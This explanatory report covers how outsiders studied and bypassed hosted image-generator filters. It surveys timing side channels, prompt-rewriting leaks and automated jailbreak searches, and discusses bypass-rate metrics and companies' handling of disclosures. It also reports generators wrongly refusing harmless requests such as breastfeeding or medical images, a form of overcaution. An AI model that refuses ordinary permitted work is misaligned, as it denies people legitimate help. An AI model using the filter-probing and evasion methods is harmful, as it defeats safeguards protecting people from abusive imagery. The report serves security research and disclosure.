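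Tests like these can reveal individual entries on a list, but not how long the list is or whether there is another filter behind it. The results also go out of date quickly. When Nathan asked Midjourney's owner, David Holz, about her findings, he said he was already trying out a replacement that "won't rely on 'banned words'".

### Prompts that one version refused and the other accepted

Villa and colleagues had the same access to DALL-E as any customer, through ChatGPT and OpenAI's programming interface. They took 42 problematic prompts from earlier studies, translated them into 27 languages, and sent each version to DALL-E 3 with three different introductions, for a total of 3,402 prompts.

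The researchers first wanted to know whether DALL-E 3 had inherited DALL-E 2's filters. If it had, it would refuse everything that DALL-E 2 refused, even if it also had new filters. A single prompt that DALL-E 2 refused and DALL-E 3 accepted would rule this out. A prompt that only DALL-E 3 refused would prove much less, because DALL-E 3 could have the old filters and a new one.

The researchers sent 84 of the prompts to both DALL-E 2 and DALL-E 3. Both systems accepted 47 and refused 18. DALL-E 3 refused 11 that DALL-E 2 accepted, and DALL-E 2 refused 8 that DALL-E 3 accepted. The totals were close, with 26 refusals from DALL-E 2 and 29 from DALL-E 3, so comparing them alone would have hidden the disagreement on 19 prompts.

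The one other explanation for the eight counterexamples was that DALL-E 3 might apply the old filter after rewriting the prompt, when the text was milder than the one DALL-E 2 had refused. To test this, Villa and colleagues took the 100 most problematic rewritten prompts that DALL-E 3 had returned and sent them unchanged to DALL-E 2, which refused 23 of them. DALL-E 3 had accepted the same wording, so it could not have been applying DALL-E 2's filter to the rewritten text.

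They used the same reasoning to check whether DALL-E relied on OpenAI's Moderation API, which outsiders can use on its own. DALL-E 3 accepted 19 prompts that the Moderation API flagged as harmful, and it made pictures from 11 rewritten prompts that the API flagged. DALL-E 2 accepted one flagged prompt. The researchers concluded that neither version appeared to use the API to reject prompts.

This conclusion is less certain than the first. The counterexamples show that DALL-E 3 didn't use the public service at its normal threshold, but OpenAI could have run the same classifier with a more lenient threshold. DALL-E 3 refused 344 of the 363 prompts that the service flagged. This overlap doesn't show that DALL-E 3 used the service, since two unrelated filters for the same kind of content would often agree.

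### How long a refusal takes

A side channel is information that a system reveals unintentionally, for example through how long it takes to answer. Looking up a word in a list takes almost no time, while generating a picture takes several seconds. If a refusal arrives before the system could have made a picture, it must come from a check on the text. If it arrives when the picture would have been ready, an image filter may have blocked the picture. The second inference is weaker because a busy server can also delay a refusal.

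Villa and colleagues tried this on DALL-E 2 with 25 words and names that it refused, including the names of political leaders. They paired each one with an altered spelling and alternated between the two, so that a temporary slowdown would affect both. They took the median time for each. DALL-E 2 refused all the original words within 0.25 seconds. It also refused the altered spellings, but always after more than 0.25 seconds, and those times varied much more. If the two groups took equally long, a gap this large would occur by chance less than once in 1,000 experiments.

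A blocklist would explain the fast refusals, because it matches exact spellings. The slower ones indicate a second check that caught what the list missed. Villa and colleagues suggest that this check compared CLIP embeddings, which takes more computation than looking up a word, but they say they could not determine how it worked. A classifier run on the whole prompt might produce similar times.

DALL-E 3's fastest refusal took about 1.07 seconds, while DALL-E 2's took less than 0.14 seconds. Either the language model rewrote each prompt before any filter examined it, or DALL-E 3's first filter was slower. The researchers favour the first explanation because DALL-E 3 sometimes refused a prompt and later accepted it unchanged. Random variation in the language model's rewrites would explain this if the filter examined the rewritten prompt.

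Villa and colleagues also plotted how long 3,329 requests to DALL-E 3 took through the programming interface. Most refusals came within 5 seconds, but there was a small second cluster at around 12.5 seconds, slightly later than the most common time for a successful picture. They hypothesize that an image filter caused this cluster. The timing is consistent with this, but the cluster was small and the interface gave only one total time for each request.

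The researchers could observe more of the process in ChatGPT. While the language model was rewriting a prompt, OpenAI's servers sent the new text to the user's browser piece by piece, although the page never displayed it. By recording this traffic on their own computer, the researchers could time the rewriting and the image generation separately. They reported the leak to OpenAI in October 2024.

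The baseline used harmless prompts from a public collection of captioned photographs. Over 362 runs, a cutoff of 4.8 seconds best separated rewriting, which usually took less time, from image generation, which took more. Only five rewriting times exceeded the cutoff, giving it an F1 score of 0.99.

The researchers then collected 40 error messages and measured how long after the rewriting each one arrived. There were three kinds:

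- Refusals that mentioned the content policy came before the 4.8-second line. Villa and colleagues attribute them to a check on the text.
- Messages about requesting too many pictures in a short time also came before the line. This was a useful check on the method, since OpenAI would have no reason to generate a picture before finding out whether the user was over the limit.
- Messages about an unspecified "issue" with generating the image all came after the line. The researchers hypothesize that these were refusals by an image filter.

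The third attribution is the least certain. ChatGPT's message described an error, not a refusal, and a technical failure during image generation would also come late. The researchers used prompts that were likely to trigger a filter, which makes their explanation more plausible, but timing alone can't distinguish a filter from a technical failure.

### How much rewriting softened the prompts

Villa and colleagues also compared the rewritten prompts that DALL-E 3 returned with the originals. They ran both texts through the Moderation API, which scores a text from 0 to 1 in each of 11 categories of harm. They treated the 11 scores as a list of numbers, like an embedding, and used the length of the list as a measure of the text's overall toxicity. If **o** is the list for the original prompt and **r** the list for the rewritten one, then

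change in toxicity = (‖**r**‖ − ‖**o**‖) / ‖**o**‖ × 100%

Suppose there are only two categories, and a prompt scores 0.8 for violence and 0.6 for harassment. The length of this list of scores is √(0.64 + 0.36) = 1. If the rewritten prompt scores 0.16 and 0.12, its length is 0.2, so toxicity has fallen by 80%. The cosine similarity of the two lists is still 1 because the scores have kept the same proportions. The researchers used cosine similarity to see whether a prompt's theme had changed.

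Among the 33 English prompts that DALL-E 3 accepted, the median change in toxicity was −83.72% and the mean was −64.46%. One prompt asked for a photograph of a starving child with broken bones. The language model rewrote it to describe a sad, malnourished young person with visible fractures, in a picture meant to inspire empathy. Toxicity fell by 97.81%, and thematic similarity was 74.35%.

These figures measure the wording of the prompts, and the pictures may not have become milder to the same degree. The rewritten prompts were also much longer than the originals, and their harmless details may have lowered the scores somewhat even where the harmful request remained. The result is still good evidence that rewriting worked as a filter, because OpenAI's own classifier rated the text sent to the image model as far less harmful.

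Villa and colleagues also extracted the language model's instructions for rewriting prompts. In ChatGPT, the instructions were to replace a named public figure with someone of similar gender and build who did not look like that person. In the API version, they were to vary the descent and gender of people in the pictures, which was also the aim of the words that DALL-E 2 had added in 2022. Because a language model can invent such instructions when asked for them, the researchers repeated the question and compared the answers.

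### The inferred diagram

Villa and colleagues used these tests to draw a diagram with a filter at each of the four points in the pipeline. They consider the order of the filters well supported. They based their account of how each filter works partly on their tests and partly on earlier studies and OpenAI's documents.

| Filter | What it examines | Evidence from the tests | What remains uncertain |
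|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Language model's refusal (DALL-E 3 only) | The user's prompt | DALL-E 3 sometimes refused a prompt and then accepted it | Whether the refusals came from written instructions or from the model's training |
| 2. Text check | The user's prompt in DALL-E 2, the rewritten prompt in DALL-E 3 | Very fast refusals of exact words by DALL-E 2; early content-policy messages in ChatGPT | Whether DALL-E 3 used a blocklist, a classifier or both |
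| 3. Embedding check | The text embedding | Slower refusals of altered spellings by DALL-E 2 | Whether this check used embeddings at all |
| 4. Image check | The finished picture | A small rise in refusals near 12.5 seconds; late error messages in ChatGPT | Whether the late messages were refusals, and whether the check included face recognition |

The paper is inconsistent about the third filter, similarity-based filtering in DALL-E 2. Its introduction lists this filter among the main findings, but when describing the word test, the paper says only that the second check was "possibly" of this kind. The more cautious version is accurate, because no test distinguished an embedding check from other slow text checks. The evidence is much stronger for a blocklist in DALL-E 2 and for a difference between the two versions' filters.

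### Proposed remedies

Villa and colleagues propose six remedies, the first of which is to disguise the timing of refusals. The system would draw a waiting time at random from the times that successful pictures normally take, and hold the refusal until then. If a blocklist rejects a prompt after 0.2 seconds and the system draws 11 seconds, the user waits another 10.8 seconds. Just adding a random delay would not be enough, because someone could repeat a request many times and look at the shortest wait, which would still be longer for later filters.

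To check that the delay was feasible, the researchers looked for curves that fit the normal response times. A log-normal curve fit DALL-E 2, and gamma curves, which suit a process with several steps in a row, fit DALL-E 3. Only OpenAI could install the delay, so the researchers could not test whether it worked. Users who were wrongly refused would have to wait as long as they would for a picture. The delay also couldn't fully hide a late refusal. If an image filter rejects a picture after 14 seconds, but the system had chosen to reply at 11 seconds, that time has already passed.

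A second remedy is to keep a temporary list of refused prompts and check it before anything else. A repeated prompt would then get the same quick refusal, whichever filter had caught it the first time, so repeated measurements would reveal little. Entries would expire so that the system would not block a harmless prompt permanently.

Two other remedies limit what the operator sends to users. The interface should receive only the information it needs, which would have prevented the leak in ChatGPT. The operator should also stop returning rewritten prompts and delete them from the conversation once the image model has used them. Deleting them is more reliable than telling the language model to keep them secret, because users have often gotten such models to reveal secrets. The system could restore a deleted prompt when a user asks for a variation of the last picture, since the language model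 needs it then.

The fifth proposal is to use the same filters for all of a company's image generators. Comparisons like the one with 84 prompts would then find no difference, and older models would get the newer protection. The last proposal is to translate prompts into a widely used language before filtering them. This responds to the study's bypass findings that the safeguards worked less reliably in some languages and that the language model and image model did not always interpret a prompt the same way.

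Of the proposals, only translation is mainly intended to make the filters better at recognising banned content. The others would mostly make the filters harder to study, and if OpenAI had adopted these measures earlier, Villa and colleagues could not have done much of their research. The paper also criticises OpenAI's filters for a lack of transparency and calls for shared filters that outside experts have tested. Both positions can be reasonable, since a company can publish how its filters work without giving attackers useful information each time it refuses a request. But if a company hid that information without publishing how its filters work, outsiders would know less than before.

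For future research, Villa and colleagues suggest that operators look for long runs of very similar requests that alternately produce refusals and pictures, a pattern that is common in automated attacks but rare among ordinary users. They warn that a well-funded attacker could spread the requests over many accounts and that this monitoring creates privacy risks.

### What OpenAI publishes about its filters

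At the time of the study, OpenAI had not published the design of DALL-E's filters in any detail. It has since issued system cards for its newer image generators, but outsiders can't use them to confirm what DALL-E 3 did in 2024.

OpenAI's *System Card* (2026) for ChatGPT Images 2.0 describes its core safeguards as having the same foundations as those of version 1.5, and the card for version 2.5, dated September 8, 2026, describes the same relationship to 2.0. In both cards, OpenAI writes that it added further safeguards. Version 2.0 also introduced a mode that can search the web and reason about a short prompt before making the picture, so the user's text may determine even less of what the image model receives than it did with DALL-E 3.

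The newest card is for ChatGPT Images 2.6. According to OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page, which lists these documents, it covers the model's capabilities, safety evaluations, safeguards and how images are marked to show their origin. The page also lists a card for a classifier that detects child sexual abuse images.

Researchers can no longer repeat the DALL-E tests through the programming interface. OpenAI announced in its *Deprecation Reminder* that it would shut down DALL-E 2 and DALL-E 3 on May 12, 2026, and Notebookcheck later confirmed that it did so that day. ChatGPT users could still reach DALL-E for a few more months, but OpenAI set August 30 as the end of that access, according to Tom's Guide's *You have until August 30 to save your ChatGPT DALL-E images*. Villa and colleagues published their code and data, with the harmful prompts redacted, and received an award from the conference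 for these materials. Other researchers can use the materials to check the analysis or run similar tests on newer generators.

Outsiders would have to work quickly to publish their findings before a model is retired. Villa and colleagues collected some of their data in July 2024 and presented their paper 13 months later, in August 2025. OpenAI promises only three months' notice before it retires an image model. It will retire gpt-image-2, whose dated version is from April 21, 2026, on February 10, 2027, less than ten months later. If researchers had started testing that model on its first day and taken 13 months to publish, their paper would have appeared after the model closed.

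## How well do hosted filters work when outsiders measure them?

Researchers usually use a bypass rate, which many papers call an attack success rate, to measure how much banned content gets past a filter. Timing tests can't measure this, though they can suggest where a filter sits. Published bypass rates vary a lot, partly because researchers count different things.

### What counts as a bypass

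In a hypothetical test, a researcher sends 200 prompts to a hosted generator, and 120 pass the filter. Only 60 of the resulting pictures show the banned content, because the image model drew something harmless for the other 60. The bypass rate is 60% (120/200) if it counts every prompt that passes the filter, but 30% (60/200) if the picture must also show the banned content. The 30% rate is the better measure of harm, though the 60% rate is more informative about the prompt filter alone.

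Researchers also have to decide which images show the banned content. Human review is slow, so many studies use a classifier, and any mistakes it makes affect the measured bypass rate.

The number of attempts matters too. Suppose each of the 200 prompts has a 30% chance of producing banned content. Trying each prompt once gives about 60 successes. With eight tries per prompt, the chance of at least one success is

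1 − 0.7⁸ ≈ 0.94

so about 188 of the prompts would succeed, and a researcher could report 94% for the same filter. But if 60 of the prompts always work and the other 140 never do, the rate is 30% with one try or eight. A single-try rate can't distinguish these two situations.

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), writing about AI systems in general in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that two success rates are comparable only if both describe the same kind of event and the tests measure that event accurately. They draw an analogy to a medical study that compares the three-year survival rate under one treatment with the two-year rate under another. Adding more patients would not make that comparison fair.

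### The first automated test of a closed filter

Before 2023, people mostly tested these filters by hand. In May 2023, Yang and colleagues released the first version of their paper on SneakyPrompt, a program that automatically searches for prompts that get past a filter. The paper later appeared at the 2024 IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy. They describe their work as the first to get past DALL-E 2's closed filter with real sensitive content. None of the example prompts that Rando and colleagues had written for Stable Diffusion worked on DALL-E 2.

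The researchers had ChatGPT write 200 prompts for sexual, violent or disturbing pictures. They tested Stable Diffusion with each of six filters separately, and DALL-E 2 with OpenAI's own filter. The program used CLIP to check automatically whether each picture still matched the original prompt.

SneakyPrompt reports a bypass rate of 57.15% against DALL-E 2, with an average of 24.49 queries. The six filters on Stable Diffusion did worse, with an average bypass rate of 96.37% and an average of 14.68 queries.

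The DALL-E 2 figures don't fit the paper's definition of the rate as successes divided by total queries. If each search took about 24 queries and ended with at most one success, no more than about 4% of the queries could have succeeded. The 57.15% is therefore probably the share of prompts with which the program eventually succeeded. Even this doesn't fit exactly, since 57.15% of 200 prompts is 114.3, which isn't a whole number. The result describes a program that could keep trying after each refusal, not the share of people's explicit requests that DALL-E 2 accepted.

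When the researchers sent the successful prompts again, all of them worked a second time on DALL-E 2, compared with between 59% and 72% against the image filters on Stable Diffusion. A prompt filter normally returns the same result for the same text, but an image filter checks a new picture each time. The DALL-E 2 result therefore suggests that its filtering depended mainly on the text, which fits the very fast refusals that Villa and colleagues later measured.

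It is less clear whether the reused prompts still produced explicit pictures. Yang and colleagues compared sets of pictures with a collection of real sensitive images using the FID score, which is higher when two sets are less alike. Stable Diffusion's unfiltered output scored 113 and pictures of cats and dogs scored 299. The pictures from the reused DALL-E 2 prompts scored 243, closer to the cats and dogs. This is a reason to be cautious about the 100% figure, but it doesn't show that the pictures were harmless, because differences in style and small samples can also raise the score.

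### Midjourney and the newer studies

In *SurrogatePrompt*, Ba, Zhong and colleagues (2023) reported that their attacks on Midjourney's filter had success rates of 88% for political figures in violent scenes and 54.3% for gory scenes.

They suggest that a common cause of such failures is a mismatch in how the filter and the image model interpret the same text. The filter may classify a prompt as harmless even though the image model produces banned content from it. They had no access to Midjourney's filter, so this remained a hypothesis. If it is correct, an operator that improves its image model without improving the filter could make the problem worse.

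Newer papers also report high success rates, but mostly for systems other than current hosted products. *JANUS* (March 2026) reports a success rate, called ASR-8, of 43.15% on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo, compared with 25.30% for earlier work. If the 8 stands for eight attempts per prompt, and every prompt is equally likely to work, 43.15% corresponds to about 7% per attempt.

In September, Wen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) reported in *Jailbreaking Text-to-Image Models Through Cracks* that their highest success rate against several filters at once was 99.63%, on the 2022 model Stable Diffusion 1.4. They also tested Midjourney and the now retired DALL-E 3.

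Old models are convenient for this research because anyone can run Stable Diffusion 1.4 for free and compare the results with earlier papers. A high rate on such a model can show that one search method is better than another, but it is weak evidence of how often a generator that people use in late 2026 would produce banned content.

These rates are also compatible with OpenAI's own figure of 1.09% for ChatGPT Images 2.5, because the test methods differed. OpenAI used a fixed set of prompts, which may miss what a persistent attacker would find. The outside researchers used programs that changed their prompts in response to refusals, so their rates exaggerate what a typical user would encounter.

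### Eleven hosted generators in March 2026

*Evaluating Intellectual Property Guardrails of Generative Image Models* (Hoag, Modas and colleagues, 2026), a study for the electronics and entertainment company Sony, tested a wider range of products. The researchers sent 1,809 prompts about fictional characters, celebrities and company logos to eleven hosted generators from Amazon, Google, OpenAI, Runway and Stability AI. They also ran three models with released weights on their own machines.

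For each prompt, they recorded whether the generator refused, made a picture without recognisable protected content, or made a picture with it. They could therefore report refusals separately from pictures with protected content, and avoid the confusion between 60% and 30% in the invented example.

Stability AI's hosted models refused about 1% of the prompts, and Amazon's Titan Image G2 refused about 50%. Models from the same company had similar refusal rates, which suggests they shared filters or at least rules. The three models the researchers ran themselves refused none of the prompts. Most of the 14 models produced recognisable protected content for 30% to 45% of the prompts.

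A generator's average refusal rate can hide large differences between subjects. When a prompt named its subject, Amazon's two models and Runway's Gen-4 Image refused about 80% of the time, and most of the prompts they accepted were for logos. DALL-E 3, by contrast, refused prompts for logos more often than those in any other category.

Refusal rates also don't fully measure protection. Prompts about celebrities had the second-lowest refusal rate of the five categories, but produced recognisable pictures far less often than prompts in any other category. The generators may have drawn poor likenesses, or the automatic judge may have been bad at recognising faces.

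That judge was Qwen3-VL, which Hoag and colleagues chose after testing 14 models on 14,809 labelled images. It was right only 67.7% of the time, with an F1 score of 71.3%. These figures imply that it flagged about 86% of the images with protected content, but also about 48% of those without it. If it judged the 120 pictures in the invented example, it would flag about 52 of the 60 banned ones and 29 of the 60 harmless ones, so the researcher would report a bypass rate of about 40% instead of 30%.

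The judge may have been right in some of these false alarms, because the labels recorded only whether an image showed one particular character, person or logo, while the judge looked for any of them. Still, the 30% to 45% range may be too high. The differences in refusals are more reliable, because the researchers took them from the error codes the services returned.

A recognisable logo isn't necessarily a filter failure, since a company may allow users to generate logos. Hoag and colleagues say their results should not be used to judge whether a company meets its legal obligations.

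### Refusals of harmless requests

Bypass rates don't count false positives, so other researchers have measured how often hosted generators refuse acceptable requests.

In *Exploring the Boundaries of Content Moderation in Text-to-Image Generation*, Riccio, Curto and Oliver (2024) sent 161 prompts to five hosted generators. Three were from Stability AI, and the others were Midjourney and the version of DALL-E 3 in Microsoft's Bing. Most of the prompts asked for realistic pictures of people in situations that can carry a stigma, including illness, childbirth and poverty. By the researchers' count, the generators censored 24.17% of the 805 attempts.

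Every generator except Midjourney refused to draw a breastfeeding baby or a person with anorexia. None of them produced a correct picture of someone giving birth. All five refused any prompt that contained the word "nude", including one for museum visitors looking at a sculpture. All five accepted a prompt for a mafia boss, though four refused one for a pole dancer.

The 24.17% isn't a false positive rate, because some prompts were for subjects that a company might reasonably refuse, such as a Nazi official. Some refusals also followed published rules, such as OpenAI's guidelines, which restricted nudity, politics and health. A filter that blocks a picture of an illness because the company has banned the subject is working as intended.

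In *OVERT*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2025) built a test for wrongful refusals. They used Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash to write harmless prompts that a filter might flag as dangerous. One asked for a tutorial on using fireworks to destroy infrastructure in the video game Minecraft. The same model then removed any prompts it classified as harmful. People checked a sample of the remaining prompts and judged more than 92% in every category to be harmless.

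The main test used 1,800 of these prompts, 200 in each of nine categories, including privacy, violence and sexual content. Gemini also turned them into harmful versions, and 1,785 of those remained after checking. The researchers had to test ChatGPT by hand, so they used only 100 prompts per category for it. They also included Stable Diffusion 3.5 with a separate safety checker. This setup is not a hosted service but is useful for comparison.

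| Generator | Harmless prompts refused | Harmful prompts refused | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| DALL-E 3, programming interface | 18.5% | 57.2% | 38.7 |
| Imagen 3 | 29.1% | 48.6% | 19.5 |
| FLUX1.1 Pro | 35.9% | 54.6% | 18.7 |
| DALL-E 3 in ChatGPT | 51.7% | 76.3% | 24.6 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large with safety checker | 2.0% | 3.0% | 1.0 |

Cheng and colleagues found a strong correlation between safety and wrongful refusals. For example, DALL-E 3 refused 19.1 percentage points more of the harmful prompts in ChatGPT than through the programming interface, but also 33.2 points more of the harmless ones. The researchers speculate that OpenAI set stricter rules in ChatGPT because it serves the general public.

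But DALL-E 3, when used through the programming interface, refused fewer harmless prompts and more harmful ones than either Imagen 3 or FLUX1.1 Pro. A company whose filter blocks too much can therefore fix it without allowing more harmful pictures, if it can build a filter that distinguishes harmful from harmless requests more accurately.

In the category of illegal activities, some filters refused harmless prompts more often than harmful ones. ChatGPT refused 74% of the harmless prompts and 67% of the harmful ones, while FLUX1.1 Pro refused 72.5% and 58.4%, respectively.

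The researchers also tried rewriting prompts to reduce refusals. When Gemini reworded the harmless prompts about illegal activities, ChatGPT's refusal rate fell from 74% to 3%. However, human reviewers found that only 44% of the reworded prompts kept their original meaning.

Ordinary users would probably see fewer wrongful refusals than the table shows. Cheng and colleagues kept only prompts that another AI model, Chameleon-7B, often refused, so the test cases are unusually difficult. They also tried to stop DALL-E 3 from rewriting prompts, as it usually does.

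Most of the evidence on newer products' filters comes from studies of other subjects. For *IMPLICIT-Bench*, a study of stereotypes, Dai, Liu and colleagues (2026) requested three pictures for each of 1,831 everyday scenes, such as a person sprinting on a track. Google's Nano Banana 2 returned no picture for 21.2% of the requests, and most of those failures involved race, religion or profession. OpenAI's GPT Image 2 returned no picture for 0.3%. The prompts came from collections of known stereotypes, so they may have triggered more refusals than a random selection of everyday scenes would.

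GPT Image 2 still refuses some harmless requests. *The GenAI4IDN Benchmark 3.0* (2026), a test of AI tools for designing interactive stories, reports that the model refused to draw a map for a game about escaping from a mental hospital. Some of the tested tools' refusals disappeared when the researchers repeated the request. Riccio and colleagues sent each prompt to each generator only once, so chance may also explain some of the refusals they recorded.

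## To whom were the flaws reported, and what did the companies answer?

Between 2022 and 2026, academic researchers, a Microsoft engineer, an artist and a security company reported filter weaknesses to the developers of Stable Diffusion and to companies that offered OpenAI's models. Some reports got a frank admission, some a denial and some no reply. The companies had mostly built their reporting systems for ordinary software flaws, such as those that let someone break into a customer's account, and the systems weren't well suited to reports of filters letting through images they should block.

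### Stable Diffusion's developers, 2022

Rando and colleagues shared their analysis of the safety checker with the Stable Diffusion team and with the researchers who had built the model into Hugging Face's software. These developers acknowledged that the filter was far from perfect. They said they had hidden the 17 concepts to limit users' exposure to explicit content.

Hugging Face's documentation gave a different reason for hiding the concepts, to make reverse-engineering less likely. Both reasons may be true, but the developers could have spared users explicit words without secrecy by putting the list behind a link with a warning, as Rando and colleagues did with their own disturbing pictures. The researchers called the developers' reason valid but thought the disadvantages of hiding the concepts outweighed it.

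The paper describes the exchange briefly and mentions no promise to change the filter. CompVis added a model card in November, but it was mostly blank.

Rando and colleagues also recommended that every team with a popular model have a formal security policy and a dedicated contact for reports. This would have helped anyone who found a flaw in Stable Diffusion's checker, because they had to work out whether CompVis, Stability AI or Hugging Face could do something about it.

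### SneakyPrompt, 2023

Yang and colleagues told OpenAI and Stability AI about SneakyPrompt, their automatic search program. According to the later version of their paper, OpenAI did not reply, while Stability AI said it wanted to develop stronger filters with the researchers.

OpenAI may still have acted on the report. The operator of a hosted generator can change a filter without telling anyone, and the researchers would notice only if they sent their old prompts again. Even then, a refusal would not show whether OpenAI had improved the filter in general or blocked only the prompts it had received. If it had blocked only those prompts, SneakyPrompt could have looked for others that got past the filter.

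### Shane Jones's report to Microsoft and OpenAI

Shane Jones was a principal software engineering lead at Microsoft, which used DALL-E 3 in its image generator, Designer. He did not help develop the tool and tested it in his spare time, according to The Decoder's *Microsoft makes changes to its AI image generator* (2024). In early December 2023, he found what he believed was a way past DALL-E 3's safeguards. GeekWire, a technology news site, later published his account of what followed.

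Jones told his managers about the problem on December 1, and they instructed him to use Microsoft's internal system for reporting security incidents. The team that ran the system closed the case the same day. It replied that it monitored Microsoft's corporate network and user accounts for threats, that the problem he reported didn't seem to affect either, and that he should send feedback through OpenAI's website. He submitted the details there on December 9 and received no reply.

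On December 14, Jones posted an open letter on LinkedIn urging OpenAI's board to withdraw DALL-E 3. His manager soon told him that Microsoft's legal department demanded he delete the post immediately and would explain why later. He deleted it. Jones says he asked repeatedly for the explanation over the next month and offered information that could help fix the flaw, but the legal department never contacted him.

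The security team had followed its own rules, since the flaw gave nobody access to a Microsoft account. But Microsoft also ran a product based on DALL-E 3, with its own safeguards, and the team's reply did not address whether the flaw affected that product.

On January 30, 2024, Jones wrote to two US senators, a member of the House of Representatives and the attorney general of Washington state, where Microsoft has its headquarters. He asked them to look into the risks of DALL-E 3 and how the companies handled them. He also wanted the government to create a system that employees could use to report AI risks without fear of retaliation.

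Microsoft then told GeekWire that it had investigated and confirmed that the technique did not bypass the filters in any of its image generators. OpenAI told GeekWire that it had investigated the report as soon as it received it, and that the technique did not bypass its safety systems either.

The press reports don't describe the technique, so readers can't check who was right. The two sides may have meant different things by a bypass. OpenAI said it filtered every generated picture before the user saw it. If a banned request gets past the prompt filter but the image filter stops the picture, a tester can say one filter failed while the company says its safeguards worked. This is only one possible explanation, and Jones wrote that his further research showed DALL-E 3 could produce violent and disturbing pictures.

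There is clearer evidence for Jones's claim that he had raised the matter inside Microsoft first. Microsoft said it had recommended its internal reporting system so that it could test his concerns before he made them public. Jones answered that he had used the system on December 1, and he quoted the reply that closed his case. Microsoft later added to its statement that it had encouraged him to report the problem to OpenAI, and that one of its senior product leaders had passed on his feedback.

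### The Taylor Swift images

In the week before Jones sent his letter, explicit fake pictures of Taylor Swift spread on X and other sites. 404 Media's *Microsoft Closes Loophole That Created AI Porn of Taylor Swift* traced them to the forum 4chan and a Telegram channel where people used Designer to make sexual pictures of celebrities. Designer was therefore a likely source, but Microsoft said their origin was unclear.

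On Friday, January 26, Microsoft told 404 Media that it was investigating and that people who repeatedly tried to make banned content could lose access to the service. By Monday, it had changed the tool. SiliconANGLE (2024), citing 404 Media, wrote that the new protections included stronger filtering of users' prompts. VentureBeat, also relying on 404 Media, reported that the methods people had used to get around the filter no longer worked. Microsoft confirmed to VentureBeat that it had strengthened its safety systems but did not say how.

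Neil Turkewitz, a former executive of the American recording industry's trade association, objected that the changes were designed to protect celebrities and might still allow fake pictures of less famous people. A tool that accepts uploaded photographs can put private people at risk, but one that works only from text can draw a convincing likeness of someone only if it has learned what that person looks like. Villa and colleagues made a similar point in their study of DALL-E, which considered online abuse of people who appear often enough in the training data.

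Jones described the Swift pictures as an example of the kind of abuse he had been concerned about. The reports don't show that anyone used his technique to make them, so acting on his report might not have prevented them. Microsoft's security team had closed his case within a day without asking for a repair. After 404 Media linked Designer to the pictures, which were already causing public outrage, Microsoft tightened the filter within days.

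### The letter to the Federal Trade Commission

Jones met US Senate staff in February. On March 6, he wrote to Microsoft's board and to Lina Khan, then chair of the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection and competition regulator. O'Brien (2024) reports in *Microsoft whistleblower sounds alarm on offensive, harmful imagery* that this complaint was about Copilot Designer, Microsoft's image generator based on DALL-E 3.

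His main concern was now what the tool added to harmless requests, without users having to get around a filter. When he asked only for a car accident, some of the pictures included a sexualised woman. Other ordinary prompts led to pictures of teenagers with assault rifles or children using drugs, according to Engadget's *Microsoft engineer who raised concerns about Copilot image creator pens letter*.

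The American broadcaster CNBC independently reproduced almost every case in Jones's new complaint, using the standard version of the tool. The companies' denials in January did not answer this complaint, because they concerned the technique he had reported in December. CNBC's results don't show that the December technique worked.

Jones had repeatedly asked Microsoft to withdraw the tool until it had better safeguards. After the company refused, he asked it to warn users and restrict the app to adults. The Android version was rated "E for Everyone". He also asked the board for an independent review of how Microsoft handled reports of AI incidents. He told CNBC that the Copilot team received more than 1,000 complaints a day and that, from what he had heard, it didn't have the resources to investigate them all.

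Jones told the Associated Press that the "core issue" was in DALL-E 3, but that people using the model through ChatGPT would not get the same harmful pictures. OpenAI and Microsoft had added different safeguards to the model, and he said the ones in ChatGPT already dealt with many of the problems. If he was right, Microsoft could have fixed much of what he reported without waiting for OpenAI to change the model.

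The commission confirmed receiving the letter but declined to say more. Microsoft thanked Jones for testing its technology and again pointed to its internal reporting channels.

By March 8, Copilot Designer was refusing several of these prompts, including short phrases from the American abortion debate and a slang reference to cannabis, The Decoder wrote, citing CNBC. The tool also refused to draw children playing assassins with assault rifles, and it warned users that repeated violations could lead to suspension. It still produced images of violent car crashes and Disney characters. Microsoft told CNBC, in a statement quoted by Neowin, that it was continuously adjusting its filters and adding controls.

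Blocking a political phrase is a crude fix, because the phrase was harmless and the fault was that the model produced violent pictures in response to it. The block also stops a teacher from making a poster for a lesson on the abortion debate. An image filter that reliably detected violence could have stopped the violent pictures and still let the teacher have an acceptable one.

The Decoder also reports that Josh McDuffie, an artist outside the company, showed in late December 2023 that certain prompts could make Copilot Designer produce gory pictures of well-known politicians. He said he had been reporting the problem to Microsoft for weeks without an answer.

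### The leak in ChatGPT, 2024

On October 19, 2024, Villa and colleagues told OpenAI that rewritten prompts were leaking to users' browsers. OpenAI acknowledged the report three days later. The researchers also sent the company their paper before publication to inform it of the timing measurements and the bypasses.

The leak was much more like an ordinary software flaw than anything Jones or Yang and colleagues had reported. OpenAI could stop it by no longer sending the text, and anyone could check the fix by recording the traffic again. The paper's disclosure statement mentions only that OpenAI acknowledged the report, not whether it fixed the leak.

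### A repair that did not last, 2026

A bypass is harder to repair because a slightly different prompt may still work. In January 2026, Mindgard reported to OpenAI that its staff had gotten ChatGPT to make nude pictures and then to put public figures' faces on them. OpenAI replied that it had fixed the problem, but Mindgard changed its prompt slightly and still got concerning pictures, according to the security company Malwarebytes.

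OpenAI may have blocked the original wording without fixing the underlying weakness. A refusal of the reported prompt shows only that one version no longer works, so a company has to try many variations to test the repair. But Mindgard's second result doesn't show how often such variations succeeded, and both security companies have a commercial interest in drawing attention to such weaknesses.

### What OpenAI's bug bounties cover

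OpenAI directs security researchers to an email address for disclosures and to its page on Bugcrowd, a platform that hosts bug bounty programmes, in which companies pay outsiders for reports of flaws. It also publishes a policy on coordinated disclosure.

OpenAI's security bounty on Bugcrowd excluded jailbreaks, which are ways of getting a model to ignore its safety restrictions. OpenAI said that safety problems are "not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed" and often require substantial research, and it asked people to report them through a separate form. It would pay for a problem with a model's output only if the problem also had a security impact that OpenAI could verify directly on a service covered by the bounty.

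The rule has a practical reason. Once a company fixes a flaw that exposes customers' files, it doesn't have to pay for that flaw again, but changing a few words in a prompt may be enough to bypass a filter again after a fix. If OpenAI had paid for every working prompt, someone running a program like SneakyPrompt could have kept collecting rewards. The rule also gives people who find bypasses less reason to report them.

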